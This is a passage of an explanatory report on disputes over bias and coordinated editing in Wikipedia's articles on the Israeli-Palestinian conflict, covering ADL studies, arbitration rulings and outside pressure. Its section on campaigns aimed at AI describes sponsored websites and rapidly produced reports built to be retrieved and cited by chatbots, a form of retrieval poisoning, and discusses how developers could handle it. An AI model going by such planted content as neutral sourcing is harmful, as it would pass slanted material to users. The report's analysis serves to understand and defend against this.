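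As Adelson points out, the 91% figure doesn't establish that every one of those edits was wrong. It also lacks a baseline. If edits by people with clean records survive on the same six pages at about the same rate, the figure doesn't show anything particular about banned editors. The ADL could have calculated that rate, as well as the rate for a banned editor on the pro-Israel side. A simple count also gives a repaired link the same weight as the removal of several paragraphs.

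An edit's survival also isn't good evidence that it was sound, since older text usually stays when editors can't agree. For example, the opening of the article on Zionism says that the movement achieved its goal through colonisation and that Zionists wanted a state with as few Palestinian Arabs as possible. Editors argued over this, and in February 2025 they froze discussion of it for a year, so the wording would have survived that year whether or not it was good. The main wording is still there now that the freeze has ended, which might mean that most editors accept it or that they are tired of the subject.

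The study's individual examples are more informative than its percentage. On 10 October 2023, three days after the Hamas-led attack, an editor moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism, human rights abuses and use of human shields and child soldiers from the article on Hamas to a separate one called "Criticism of Hamas". The main article was getting close to a million views a day, and the separate one only thousands. Editors do split long articles, but the neutrality policy discourages separating criticism from the main article, and the timing was especially bad because so many people were reading about Hamas that week. The ADL has a good case here, and would still have one if other editors had reversed the move a month later.

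The changes to the article on the Gaza war are harder to assess. In November 2023 the same editor whose edits the researchers had counted removed about 17,000 characters, including descriptions of and sources on victims whom attackers had bound with wire and burned, sexual violence and an attempted beheading. Two days later the editor removed another 7,400, including testimony from soldiers and from ZAKA, an Israeli volunteer organisation that recovers the dead. The ADL complains that the article now says only that such acts reportedly happened.

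Some of this could have been ordinary editing. The article covers a long war, and Wikipedia has separate pages on the attack and on the sexual violence, where readers would expect the detail. Some early accounts from ZAKA volunteers also turned out to be false. But a United Nations envoy reported in March 2024 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that attackers had committed rape, so a blanket "reportedly" would now need justification. The 91% figure does not separate justified deletions from unjustified ones, which would require checking each removed passage against the sources.

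The ADL also looked for people who might be carrying on the banned editors' work. Israel National News breaks down the ADL's list of 19 active accounts into eight from the original group, none of them under sanction, and 11 new ones. Among 229 articles that at least two of the accounts had edited, the 11 new accounts had made the most recent edit on about 60%. The ADL treats the most recent edit as in effect the current text of the page, which is a mistake because the last editor may have changed only a date in an article that somebody else mostly wrote. Its figures for individual accounts are better. One account edited the Zionism article 543 times, adding about 193,000 characters and removing about 188,000, so it largely rewrote the article while barely changing its length. Judging whether the rewriting was slanted would still require reading it.

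One result in the study suggests that sanctions or publicity can work. Coordinated activity by the original group fell by about 95%. The ADL links this drop to the scrutiny that followed its first report on the group, in March 2025. But the eight topic bans had come two months earlier, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Checking the work of banned editors

The Committee's founding limit largely explains why nobody reviewed the edits. A finding of misconduct concerns the editor. Wikipedia lets anyone revert edits that violate a ban, but editors judge the banned person's earlier edits on their merits, like everyone else's. This is fair if the Committee banned someone for insults, because a rude person's paragraph on the Oslo Accords may be excellent. It makes much less sense if the Committee found that the editor had misrepresented sources, because that finding is a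 specific reason to distrust text that readers still rely on.

According to The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* (2026), the ADL wants the Wikimedia Foundation to verify the identities of people who edit sensitive subjects, end anonymous editing and set up a team to deal with antisemitic bias. Identity checks might make sockpuppets rarer, but they would also create a list of names useful to anyone who wanted to harass editors, and they would not change what is already in the articles. An audit, which the ADL's chief executive also called for, is more relevant.

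After finding that an editor had misrepresented sources, the Arbitration Committee could ask volunteers to check that editor's citations in the affected articles. It could do this without ruling on content, because the arbitration policy allows it to propose ways for the community to resolve a content dispute. The volunteers would keep the accurate citations and fix the rest, and editors could dispute each correction on the talk page as usual.

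Wikipedia already does something similar for copyright. When editors find that someone has repeatedly copied text from elsewhere, volunteers list that person's substantial contributions and check them one by one. The work is slow, and some reviews have been open for years. Checking whether a sentence about Gaza matches its source would usually take longer than checking whether somebody copied it, and the volunteers would have to agree on what the source meant.

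## Organised campaigns and outside pressure

Many of Wikipedia's rules depend on editors forming their views independently. The one-revert rule and the word cap apply to each account, and an editor closing a discussion will usually treat 30 similar comments as the views of 30 independent people. Groups that coordinate in private can exploit this, and groups on both sides of the conflict have done so. Other campaigners have pressured editors or the Wikimedia Foundation, and the Israeli government has paid contractors to influence AI chatbots directly.

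### How coordinated editing works

Wikipedia editors may tell other people about a discussion. An editor who opens a request for comment on the name of the West Bank barrier can post a neutral notice to the volunteer groups for both Israel and Palestine. If she instead emails ten people she expects to agree with her, she is canvassing, which means recruiting selected people to sway the outcome. Editors call such recruits "meatpuppets", by analogy with sockpuppets.

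Sockpuppets, which are multiple accounts run by one person, leave technical traces. A small group of trusted volunteers can check which internet addresses and browsers an account has used, and other editors can compare phrasing, spelling mistakes and hours of activity. Ten recruited people using their own computers leave much less evidence. Even if several accounts arrive at an obscure discussion within an hour, they may be honest editors who follow the same page. Investigators usually need the messages to prove recruitment, so the public mostly knows about campaigns whose messages somebody leaked.

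In 2008, The Electronic Intifada published leaked emails from the Committee for Accuracy in Middle East Reporting in America (CAMERA), a pro-Israel media watchdog. The emails proposed that recruits edit unrelated subjects until other editors elected them as administrators, then use their powers against pro-Palestinian editors. At least five editors received lifetime bans. A recruit's early edits would have been genuine, so the plan would have been hard to detect from the edits alone, and the later 500-edit threshold would not have stopped it.

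Other groups recruited openly. In August 2010 the Yesha Council, which represents Israeli settlements in the West Bank, and the group My Israel ran a course on editing Wikipedia from a Zionist point of view. Naftali Bennett, then the council's director and later Israel's prime minister, said they did not want to turn Wikipedia "into a propaganda arm", only to show the other side. The chairman of the Association of Palestinian Journalists responded by calling on Palestinian institutions to make articles more pro-Palestinian. Teaching sympathetic people to edit doesn't break the canvassing rule, though pupils who set out to promote one side will soon come into conflict with the neutrality policy. Teachers are canvassing if they tell pupils which discussions to join and what to support.

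Two other cases involved employees of advocacy groups. In 2013 Wikipedia indefinitely barred the online communications editor of the pro-Israel group NGO Monitor from articles on the Arab-Israeli conflict. He had edited with a bias, concealed where he worked and misused a second account. In July 2023 the Kohelet Policy Forum, a conservative Israeli think tank, confirmed that a staff member had used sockpuppets on Hebrew Wikipedia, against the forum's rules as well as the site's. Calling this an operation by the forum would also require evidence that managers knew. English Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee could not act because it has no authority over the Hebrew edition.

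In early 2024, the Committee banned three editors over a pro-Israel email campaign. After the October 7 attacks, one of them had begun directing others to articles on subjects such as the use of human shields. One also urged colleagues to vote to delete or merge an article that called the war in Gaza a genocide.

### The Tech for Palestine group

The best-documented campaign on the other side involved Tech for Palestine, a pro-Palestinian coalition of technology workers. In September 2024 Jewish Insider reported that some of its members were coordinating edits in a Discord channel. They listed pages to edit, asked each other for specific changes and shared instructional videos. In one of their guides, they called Wikipedia "a battleground for narratives".

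In December 2024 the Committee sanctioned members of the group for canvassing and found that they had encouraged others to game the 500-edit threshold.

The following spring Jewish Journal published a 244-page dossier on the channel. The Committee had already received it but had not read it. An anonymous person had emailed a download link, but the arbitrator who saw the email did not open the link for security reasons and wrongly assumed that the attachments contained the same material. Another arbitrator said that the dossier added almost nothing to what the Committee already had, and that somebody had forgotten "a couple emails out of literally thousands".

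On 25 April 2025 the Committee announced that it had reviewed the dossier and considered the concerns "adequately addressed". Several of the editors named in it had stopped after a handful of edits, so the Committee decided to take no action unless they returned. Another editor worked on French Wikipedia, where the Committee has no authority, and the Committee found no wrongdoing by one other. It also banned two editors from the whole site for coordination and canvassing, using evidence that did not come from the Discord server. Only one of the two was named in the dossier, and nobody has established a link between the other and the channel.

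Later accounts often mix up these rulings. One describes a single decision in January 2024 that barred 11 editors, seven of them pro-Palestinian and three pro-Israel, which adds up to only ten. This account probably combines three sanctions from December 2024 with the eight topic bans of January 2025, and gets the year wrong.

| Ruling | Subject | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Pro-Israel canvassing by email | Three bans |
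| December 2024 | Tech for Palestine channel | One site ban, one topic ban and one loss of extended-confirmed rights |
| January 2025 | The fifth arbitration case | Eight topic bans |
| April 2025 | Coordination outside Wikipedia, on separate evidence | Two site bans |

The December row counts only editors named in the dossier. Another account of that ruling lists two indefinite bans and three lesser restrictions, some of which may apply to editors the dossier did not name.

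The April bans also show how much depends on private evidence. Two weeks earlier, an editor had publicly accused the two people and two others of being meatpuppets for one another. That investigation closed without action, but the Committee later banned two of the four on evidence it did not publish. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the bans were fair or whether the other two were treated too leniently. One critic called the Committee's response "toothless" because an alleged organiser of six months of canvassing had received only a topic ban. An arbitrator replied that each member may have had different reasons for a vote, so other editors have little idea what penalty canvassing normally carries.

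The group's known output was small. One estimate, which its compilers described as conservative, was 260 edits on 114 articles. In *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (2026), a summary of its own research, Tech for Palestine replied that 260 edits over eight months is fewer than an experienced editor makes in a day, and that none were to the core articles on the conflict. The comparison is reasonable for minor corrections, but not for carefully written paragraphs, which take much longer. Edit counts also don't capture the main danger of canvassing, which is its effect on discussions. The closer of the "Gaza genocide" title discussion put the division at about 31 to 27, so five recruits could have reversed it with one edit each. There is no evidence that this happened. To find out what the channel achieved, someone would have to match its messages to the discussions its members joined.

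### The ban on Larry Sanger

The most famous person banned for canvassing is Larry Sanger, Wikipedia's co-founder. On Friday 19 June 2026 he proposed a "WikiProject Intellectual Diversity", a volunteer group that would push for more usable sources and what he considered genuine neutrality. He then posted a link to editors' discussion of the proposal to his roughly 90,000 followers on X. By Monday the community had banned him.

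Bri and colleagues reported that the closer found a "clear consensus" for the ban. Participants generally agreed that Sanger had canvassed outside Wikipedia and was not there to build an encyclopedia, and many thought his actions amounted to calls for "outing", or publishing editors' identities. Some wanted a milder sanction, such as a topic ban, but there was no consensus for one. The procedure was also disputed, and a second administrator reimposed the ban after a ten-hour interval that allowed the discussion to run for its required time.

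Sanger told Aaron Bandler, in *Wikipedia bans co-founder indefinitely for promoting ‘anti-bias initiative’* (2026), that he had been recruiting members for his project, which the rules allow, and keeping followers informed. He said he had not asked them to "take my side or even to weigh in". He called the whole process a "kangaroo court" and the accusation of outing a "harmful lie", saying that he wanted certain high-ranking editors to be required to disclose their names but opposed doxxing anyone.

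His defence against the canvassing charge is weaker than it sounds. He had spent two years telling his audience that Wikipedia is biased, so he didn't need to tell them which side to take, and a link was enough to bring people in. Editors also cited a podcast interview in which he urged people who saw an anti-Hindu bias to join and "learn how to play the game". The outing accusation seems much weaker than the canvassing one, because proposing that powerful editors should have to give their names is different from publishing someone's identity.

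The penalty is also hard to reconcile with the Committee's earlier decision to give the alleged organiser on Discord only a topic ban. Different people made the two decisions, and the community considered Sanger's wider record as well as the post. Even so, punishing a public link more severely than months of private coordination gives organisers of future campaigns a reason to keep them secret.

### Pressure on editors and the Foundation

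Editors took the suggestion of outing seriously partly because of a plan by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. In January 2025 The Forward, a Jewish American newspaper, reported that Heritage intended to identify and expose editors who had added text it considered antisemitic. Heritage had sent Jewish organisations a presentation on its methods. In March editors put Heritage's website on Wikipedia's spam blacklist.

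Heritage's presentation shows what it planned, but there is still no good public evidence that it exposed anyone. In November 2026 Tech for Palestine still described the scheme as an announced plan. It also reported that some doxxed editors had received death threats, but its summary doesn't attribute their exposure to Heritage. A plan like this can do harm without being carried out, since an editor in a small town may stop editing on the subject after reading about it.

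Pressure from the US government has been more public. In April 2025 Ed Martin, then the interim US attorney for the District of Columbia, wrote to the Wikimedia Foundation accusing it of "allowing foreign actors to manipulate information and spread propaganda". He suggested that this could violate the conditions of its tax-exempt status. Losing that status would be serious for a nonprofit that relies on donations, but a US attorney can't revoke it, and Martin left the post the next month. In November 2026 campaigners still described the matter as a threat, though the foundation appears to have kept its status.

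In a bipartisan letter, 23 members of the House of Representatives cited the ADL's March 2025 report and asked the Foundation how it prevented anti-Israel bias. In August 2025 Republicans on the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into alleged bias, as part of an investigation into foreign operations and publicly subsidised academics who try to influence American opinion. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made a separate inquiry. In October 2026 the ADL was still citing the House and Senate inquiries as sources of pressure on Wikipedia, and neither seems to have led to published findings.

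The ADL described these efforts, along with its own reports, press coverage and the work of Wikipedia's editors, as "sustained, multi-front external pressure on the platform". Tech for Palestine treats the phrase as an admission that the ADL ran a campaign through Congress. The evidence shows only that politicians used the ADL's research and that the ADL welcomed the result. Tech for Palestine adds that pro-Israel political committees gave $98 million to the 26 politicians involved, though elsewhere it puts the figure at $96 million. The donations may help explain the politicians' interest in the subject, but they don't show that anyone paid for a letter.

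So far the pressure has not obviously changed the articles in the direction its supporters wanted. The opening of the "Israel" article began to state genocide as fact in December 2025, months after the House inquiry began. The effects on volunteers are easier to see. Bri and colleagues reported in July 2026 that the Foundation was enlarging its human rights team to protect them. People who wanted to attend that month's Wikimania conference in Paris had to wait up to two weeks for a security check, and the organisers kept the venue's address off the internet. The conflict is only part of the reason for these precautions, because Wikipedia has other enemies, including authoritarian governments.

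### Campaigns aimed at AI

Influencing a chatbot might be easier than persuading Wikipedia's editors, because anyone can publish a website that the chatbot's retrieval system might find. The clearest documented attempt is by Clock Tower X, a firm run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign for a time. American law requires people doing political or publicity work for a foreign government to disclose it, so the firm's contracts are public. The U.S. Department of Justice register lists the firm's client as the State of Israel, through the German branch of Havas Media, an advertising company.

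Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reported that, under the original contract, Parscale's firm would run an American campaign against antisemitism, with at least 80% of the content designed for young adults and at least 50 million views a month. The contract also called for websites and content to deliver "GPT framing results on GPT conversations". In the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, Parscale confirmed that he was using websites in this way, to influence search engines and chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude. He defended the work as correcting false Iranian claims.

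*How Trump’s Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (Shaw, 2026) describes 11 websites with names such as Fact Signal and Truth About Iran. They look like the sites of independent organisations, but each carries a statement that Clock Tower X runs it "on behalf of the State of Israel". After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, the websites published articles claiming that Iranians had "celebrated" the strikes.

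The filings don't support Tech for Palestine's description of this as a $46.5 million contract "to make AI chatbots more pro-Israel". The contract began at $6 million and rose to $9 million in December 2025. In an agreement dated 2 June 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, for April to October, totalling $31.5 million. Each is for "Digital Advertising", and neither the payment schedule nor the description of the work mentions AI. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the firm had already received more than $15 million, and adding the two amounts probably produced the $46.5 million. Some of the earlier money paid for mass text messages and for advertising with Salem Media, a conservative broadcaster where Parscale is also an executive. YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026) uses the same total but more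 carefully presents the AI work as one part of the contract. Nobody has published how much went to that part.

A second Israeli-backed project produced text much faster. The Hanover Institute published 124 reports on Gaza, genocide and antisemitism in nine days, using technology designed to get content cited by chatbots (Wullman, 2026, *124 reports in nine days*). YAC News reported that AI had written much of the text. Human authors could hardly have checked the facts carefully at almost 14 reports a day.

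It is uncertain whether any of this works. The Washington Examiner's reporters could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite Clock Tower X's sites in March 2026. By October, YAC News was reporting that ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity had cited "the material", but it did not make clear whether this came from Clock Tower X or the Hanover Institute. A citation is weak evidence of influence, since a chatbot might cite an Israeli-funded page only to report Israel's position. A better test would be to ask the same question with and without the page among the retrieved documents and compare the answers. The client was apparently unimpressed with Parscale's work as a whole. "Things have only gotten worse," one Israeli complained in Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026). +972 Magazine called the effort *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (2026).

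Tech for Palestine goes further in its full report, *Israel is Attacking Wikipedia (to manipulate AI)* (2026). It counts 17 pro-Israel efforts to influence Wikipedia since 2001, nine of them still active, and argues that their real target is now AI, because chatbots learn from Wikipedia. Many of the efforts, including CAMERA's emails, are well documented. But the claim that they share the aim of influencing AI is an inference, and it can't explain the older efforts, which long predate ChatGPT. Tech for Palestine also concedes that Wikipedia's editorial controls have limited the campaigns' effect on the site. If the campaigns barely changed the articles, they can't have done much to change what models learned from them.

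Tech for Palestine's claims about AI companies also need care. It alleges that the ADL is working with OpenAI and Anthropic to "directly manipulate" their models' answers, and that the ADL has implied it has access to the chatbots' source code. An advocacy group that discusses antisemitism with a developer is trying to influence the developer, as many groups do, but this does not show that it changed any answers. Source code would also be of little use for changing them, because most of a model's behaviour comes from its training. Tech for Palestine has a stake in the dispute as well. It presents the January 2025 arbitration case as an attack that led to sanctions on six editors seen as pro-Palestinian, and its summary omits the two pro-Israel editors who received topic bans in the same ruling.

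Pro-Israel groups make the opposite accusation. On 3 November 2026 HonestReporting, a media watchdog that defends Israel, published an item titled "How Wikipedia's Anti-Israel Edits Influence AI Answers". Both organisations assume that slanted text in Wikipedia reaches chatbot users, which is plausible. But to show that a particular campaign changed an answer, either organisation would need evidence that the campaign's edit survived, that a model learned from it or retrieved it, and that the answer would otherwise have been different.

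Developers can deal with Clock Tower X's websites without settling that argument. If a page discloses its sponsor, they can treat it as Wikipedia treats a biased source and attribute its claims to the Israeli government. A retrieval system that passes along only the relevant paragraph may drop the disclosure, so developers have to keep the sponsor's name attached to the text. A system that judged sources only by how well they matched the question would have more trouble with the Hanover Institute's reports, because a publisher can write 124 pages to match 124 questions. An editor at the reliable sources noticeboard would first ask whether the institute had a reputation for checking facts, which it could not have had after nine days.

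## How balanced the articles are

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) believes that coordinated editors have slanted Wikipedia's articles against Israel, while Tech for Palestine believes that the site's controls have limited pro-Israel campaigns. Checking either claim requires measuring how balanced the articles are, and the result depends heavily on the standard used.

### Two standards of balance

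Wikipedia's standard for balance is proportion to reliable sources. Suppose that in one month of fighting, those sources give three quarters of their coverage to Israeli airstrikes on Gaza and a quarter to rocket fire at Israel. An article that splits its space the same way meets Wikipedia's standard but fails a test of equal treatment, which requires the same space for each side's attacks. A researcher who counts hostile words about Israel and about Hamas and expects similar totals is testing for equal treatment, as is a developer who runs a paired-prompt test on a chatbot.

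In *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, four Wikimedia Foundation employees and Aaron Shaw of Northwestern University advised researchers on how to study neutrality. Their main point is that nobody can judge an article's neutrality without comparing it with something else, and that there is no neutral body of text to compare it with. They suggest comparing articles on recent events with news reports, and articles on history with textbooks or expert-written encyclopedias. A slant in an article's sources can have two causes that need different remedies. Editors may have picked one-sided sources from a varied press, or the press may have ignored part of the story.

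They warn that most quantitative research leaves out due weight and measures only tone, because software can measure tone from the article alone. Sentiment analysis, which scores text as positive or negative, can't tell a neutral sentence about a death from a loaded sentence about something harmless, so a carefully worded article about a massacre will look very negative. Even checking the weight given to each view in each article could miss a bias, because editors may write balanced articles about one side's atrocities and none about the other's.

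Source counts are also incomplete. Yang and Colavizza's study of the political lean of Wikipedia's sources began with 29 million citations but could match only 16.6% of them to a polarization score. Nearly all commercial AI models have trained on Wikipedia, so when researchers use them as judges, the models' scores may partly reflect the text they are meant to assess.

Heather Ford, a communications professor at UTS in Sydney and a former member of the Foundation's advisory board, objected to a July 2025 draft of this guidance. She argued that it treated Wikipedia's definition of neutrality as the only valid one and open questions as settled, including whether articles become more neutral over time. She also disliked the instruction to "communicate in ways that strengthen Wikipedia", because the Foundation decides which research it funds and who gets its internal data. *How to Study Wikipedia's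 Neutrality*, an Institute of Network Cultures essay on the same draft, points out that the draft's list of influences on neutrality left out the Foundation.

The October version still advises researchers to ask whether what they publish will make Wikipedia "weaker or stronger". That question doesn't belong in a guide to measurement, because a finding can be both true and damaging. Ford is also right that a study using only Wikipedia's standard can show where editors break the policy but can't reveal faults in the policy itself, such as its circular reliance on sources that editors choose. But the technical advice is sound whoever gives it, and the best-known studies of the conflict articles fall well short of it.

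### Two reports on English Wikipedia

In March 2024 the World Jewish Congress published "The Bias Against Israel on Wikipedia", by the Israeli academic Shlomit Aharoni Lir. JNS describes it as a 19-page summary of two months of research (*WJC publishes research revealing the roots of Wikipedia’s anti-Israel bias*). Aharoni Lir's complaints included delegitimizing terminology, missing context, one-sided sources and links to pages such as "genocide". According to The Jerusalem Post, she combined content analysis with interviews of Israeli volunteer editors.

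The Foundation replied that the report lacked the references, quotes and links to support its findings. JPxG, sawyer-mcdonell and HaeB (2024), in *19-page PDF accuses Wikipedia of bias against Israel*, noted that the report also recommended making every change to an article traceable, which Wikipedia has done since the early 2000s. They conceded that the report's examples of slant might be accurate, but readers can't easily check them without links. Interviews with editors from one country can also suggest where to look for bias, but they can't show how common it is.

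The ADL's *Editing for Hate* (March 2025) contains far more data. Its researchers looked for editors who changed pages about Israel, Jews or Palestinians within a short time of each other, and picked out 30 they suspected of coordinating. They then compared this group with three other groups of 30 editors.

| Group of 30 editors | Messages within the group, past 12 months | Edits to the same page within an hour of each other, past 12 months | The same, past 10 years |
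|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected of coordinating | 1,012 | 19,605 | 71,855 |
| Most active on the Gaza war article | 234 | 16,063 | 45,925 |
| Most active on the China–US relations article | 36 | 815 | 4,961 |
| Random choice from the 5,000 most active editors | 6 | 42 | 486 |

The Gaza war group is the only reasonable comparison, because people who work on the same subject run into each other. The suspected editors exchanged over four times as many messages as that group, but in the past year they made only about a fifth more edits within an hour of each other. They also edited more than twice as much on average, which gave them more chances to edit around the same time. The ADL also reports that they had the shortest gaps between edits of any group, but this isn't a discovery, because the researchers had selected them for short gaps.

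In debates over whether to keep or delete articles, the suspected editors voted the same way 90% of the time, compared with 68% for the Gaza war group. This is good evidence that they were like-minded, but like-minded people can vote alike without coordinating. The ADL could have strengthened its case by running the same search for clusters of pro-Israel editors and comparing the results.

Even proof of coordination would not show that the articles are slanted. The ADL relies on examples to argue that they are. In the article on Hamas, the sentence about governments that designate it a terrorist group moved from the start of the second paragraph to near the end of the fourth. Wikipedia's policy on due weight covers where material is placed, so the move is relevant, but whether it was wrong depends on how prominently good sources mention the designation.

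The ADL also found that the suspected editors supported having an article on "Nakba denial" (denial of the flight and expulsion of Palestinians around 1948) and voted to delete one on denial of the October 7 atrocities. This could create a gap in coverage that checking individual articles would miss. To tell whether such a gap was justified, someone would still have to compare how much scholarship exists on each kind of denial.

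### Klein and Grabowski

The Foundation first responded by calling the ADL's conclusions "troubling and flawed" (WLS-AM, 2025). The historian Shira Klein, whose research the ADL had cited, gave a more useful criticism in The Forward's *Is Wikipedia a cesspool of antisemitism?* She argued that to prove foul play, the ADL had to show that Wikipedia regularly presents ideas as fact when they diverge from broadly held scholarly opinion. She found no evidence in the report that editors repeatedly contradicted peer-reviewed work.

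Klein also checked one of the ADL's examples, the November 2023 deletion of a line from the article "Palestinian political violence" that said certain Palestinian groups wanted to destroy Israel. According to the page history, the editor who removed the line objected to its grammar, and others reworded and restored it two days later. A screenshot of a deletion is weak evidence unless someone checks whether the deletion lasted, as the ADL did in its 2026 study of one banned editor's surviving changes.

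Jan Grabowski, Klein's co-author on the cited research, disagreed with her in a letter to the same newspaper. Their paper, *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (Grabowski and Klein, 2023), had concluded that a group of committed editors skewed English Wikipedia's articles on the Holocaust in Poland, for example by exaggerating how much Poles had done to save Jews. Klein stressed that this was the work of half a dozen people on one subject. Grabowski defended the findings' wider importance, replying that the weaknesses that let the editors do it were systemic, so researchers should extrapolate from the case. He wrote that he was not there to defend the ADL's report, although The Forward's headline, *Contrary to recent op-ed's conclusions, ADL report on antisemitism on Wikipedia "is accurate"*, suggests that he was endorsing it.

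Their positions are compatible. The Polish case is strong evidence that a small group can distort a whole subject on English Wikipedia, but it isn't evidence that another group has done so elsewhere. To find out, specialists would have to compare the articles with the scholarship, as Grabowski and Klein did. Nobody seems to have done this systematically for the main articles on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

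### The Arabic edition

*Captured Knowledge*, the World Jewish Congress's March 2026 report on Arabic Wikipedia, used a better design. It examined nine articles as they stood on 13 December 2025, linked to those exact versions, classified their citations and compared the text with the English equivalents.

Wikipedia's Arabic and English articles on the conflict differ greatly. The Arabic article on the October 7 attacks is titled "Operation Al-Aqsa Flood", Hamas's name for them, and describes a military operation against "occupation forces". The Arabic article on sexual violence during the attacks has about 500 words, while the English one has more than 8,000. The Arabic article also falsely states that the released hostage Amit Soussana retracted her account of being assaulted. The English article on the Arab–Israeli conflict mentions the 850,000 Jews who fled or were expelled from Arab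 countries after the 1948 war, but the Arabic one does not.

Some of these choices may be defensible. If most Arabic sources call the attacks "Al-Aqsa Flood", a rule in favour of common names might allow the title, and Hebrew Wikipedia has used the Israeli government's name, "Swords of Iron", for the war that followed. Other passages would fail any standard. The ADL found a section on women in the Arabic article on Hamas that reads, in translation, "We find them as mothers who raise generations in their homes", and says the mothers raise them on the love of God and jihad. The section is written in the first person plural, as if by Hamas, and an encyclopedia article should not be.

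According to the World Jewish Congress, more than a quarter of the citations in the nine articles, on average, come from partisan, terrorist-affiliated or hostile state-controlled outlets. That count includes Al Jazeera, which English Wikipedia's editors rate as generally reliable. The Arabic article on the war in Gaza has 1,016 references, of which 180 are to Al Jazeera and 18 are to a Hamas-affiliated news site. Across the whole Arabic edition, the researchers counted 68,166 links to the 32 outlets on their list. More than 45,000 were to Qatari state media, mostly Al Jazeera, and just over 2,000 were to Hamas-affiliated sites.

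Those 2,000 links are still a serious problem, and the worst article is much worse than the average. It covers Saraya al-Quds, the armed wing of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and 19 of its 39 sources are from the group's own website. An article can cite an armed group for what the group says about itself, but it shouldn't rely on the group for nearly half its sources.

*Arabic-language Wikipedia filled with terrorist propaganda, bias*, a Times of Israel report by Stub, includes the Foundation's reply. The Foundation complained that the researchers had ignored editorial context, treated one editor's views as the community's, and given no details of their methodology. The last complaint is weak, since the researchers' report lists the articles, the date and the criteria. A better objection is that four of the nine articles are about Hamas, Islamic Jihad and their armed wings, where the groups'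 own material is most likely to turn up. So although the nine articles are a good test of those pages, they are a poor sample of an edition with 1.2 million articles. The comparison with English also can't establish which edition is at fault where the two differ, particularly as the World Jewish Congress considers the English articles "imperfect and biased" too.

### The same wars in 20 languages

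Academic researchers have compared many more articles, with cruder measurements. *Framing War Across Languages* (Xia and Gomez-Zara, 2026) covers 16,058 articles on battles from 158 wars since 1900, in 20 language editions. The researchers translated the articles into English and used software to identify who did what to whom in each sentence. The software then used the verb to score each party for power and for agency, which means acting with intention or initiative. In "Jack trapped Alice", for example, Jack scores higher than Alice on both. For each battle, the researchers compared the scores of the side associated with the edition's language with those of its enemy.

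Hebrew articles portrayed their own side as more powerful and active than the enemy, and Arabic articles portrayed theirs as less so. Much of this may reflect who won. Across the 20 editions, the share of battles that a language's side had won correlated almost perfectly (0.95) with the gap in portrayed power between that side and its enemy, and the Arabic-speaking side had won only 31% of its battles. But after the researchers adjusted for battle results and editing patterns, Hebrew articles still portrayed their own side as relatively more powerful than English articles did, and Arabic articles portrayed theirs as relatively less powerful by almost exactly the same amount.

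However, an article can make a side look powerful without praising it. In Hebrew articles, the sentences that make the home side look strong are often about shooting and killing, which could make a reader admire the soldiers or condemn them. The equivalent Arabic sentences tend to be about defending and protecting, and an account of brave defenders who lose to a stronger enemy can be very flattering. The software also scored how positively each side was portrayed, but this measure was less reliable and showed no significant difference between the two sides in either language.

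An earlier study, by Aileen Oeberst and colleagues in 2020, came closer to measuring blame. It compared articles on 35 conflicts and found that each edition portrayed its own group as less immoral and less responsible than its opponents, according to Xia and Gomez-Zara. Neither study is specifically about Israel and the Palestinians. The Hebrew figures come from 108 battles, and the Arabic ones include the clash between Sudan and Ethiopia over the Al-Fashaga border area.

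Language communities that had no part in a war had similar articles about it. Xia and Gomez-Zara suggest that editors writing about their own side's wars should consult the uninvolved communities' editions. This is an easy and sensible check, but those editions may agree for reasons other than neutrality. Some editors create articles with Wikipedia's translation tools, so a Czech and a Vietnamese account of the same battle could agree because both were translated from the English one.

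Editions also differ in what their editors argue about. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (2013) listed the most contested pages in several languages. Only eight pages were contested in two of the Arabic, Persian and Hebrew editions, including "2006 Lebanon War", which was contested in Hebrew and Persian. An undisputed article isn't necessarily balanced. English Wikipedia presumes consensus for any edit that nobody disputes. Under a rule like that, a slanted article can look settled if the community shares its slant.

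### Similar rules, different editors

The wording of the neutrality rules can't explain much of the gap between Arabic and English Wikipedia. The Arabic policy requires articles to present relevant opinions from reliable sources "fairly and without bias", which is close to the English version, although the Arabic sentence doesn't mention proportion. The communities that apply the rules are very different. The Arabic edition has only a few thousand volunteer editors and several dozen administrators. According to the World Jewish Congress, it has no working arbitration committee, senior administrators have dismissed neutrality as a "Western concept", and people who add neutral wording are often reverted or sanctioned.

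This comparison doesn't isolate a single cause, because Arabic editors also rely on a different press, much of it state-controlled, and some live under governments that punish dissent. Croatian and Serbian Wikipedia are a better pair to compare because the languages are so similar. In 2024, Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill found that nationalists had been able to rewrite history on the Croatian edition for years because administrative power was concentrated. The Serbian edition, where more people shared that power, had no comparable distortions.

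The best-known study of politically mixed groups of editors is *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, which Feng Shi and colleagues published in 2019. They estimated editors' politics from the articles they worked on, and found that politically diverse groups argued more constructively and produced better articles, on social and scientific subjects as well as politics. Their measure of diversity is rough because, according to *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, the subjects editors choose are only weakly related to their stated politics. Higher quality also doesn't guarantee balance, since an article can be thorough and well sourced but still slanted.

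Shane Greenstein, Grace Gu and Feng Zhu tested more directly how mixing affects slant in 2021, using the political language that editors added or removed. They found that slanted articles attracted people with opposing views, that the most biased contributors tended to drop out, and that others moderated what they wrote. Nobody has checked the study's estimates of editors' ideology against what the editors believe. Xia and Gomez-Zara's data weakly support these findings. Articles portrayed the enemy as slightly less active where a few people had made most of the edits.

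Greenstein and colleagues studied articles on American politics, where English-speaking volunteers from both parties are plentiful and most can start editing at once. Slanted articles in that study improved as editors with opposing views arrived. On the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the 500-edit threshold slows their arrival.

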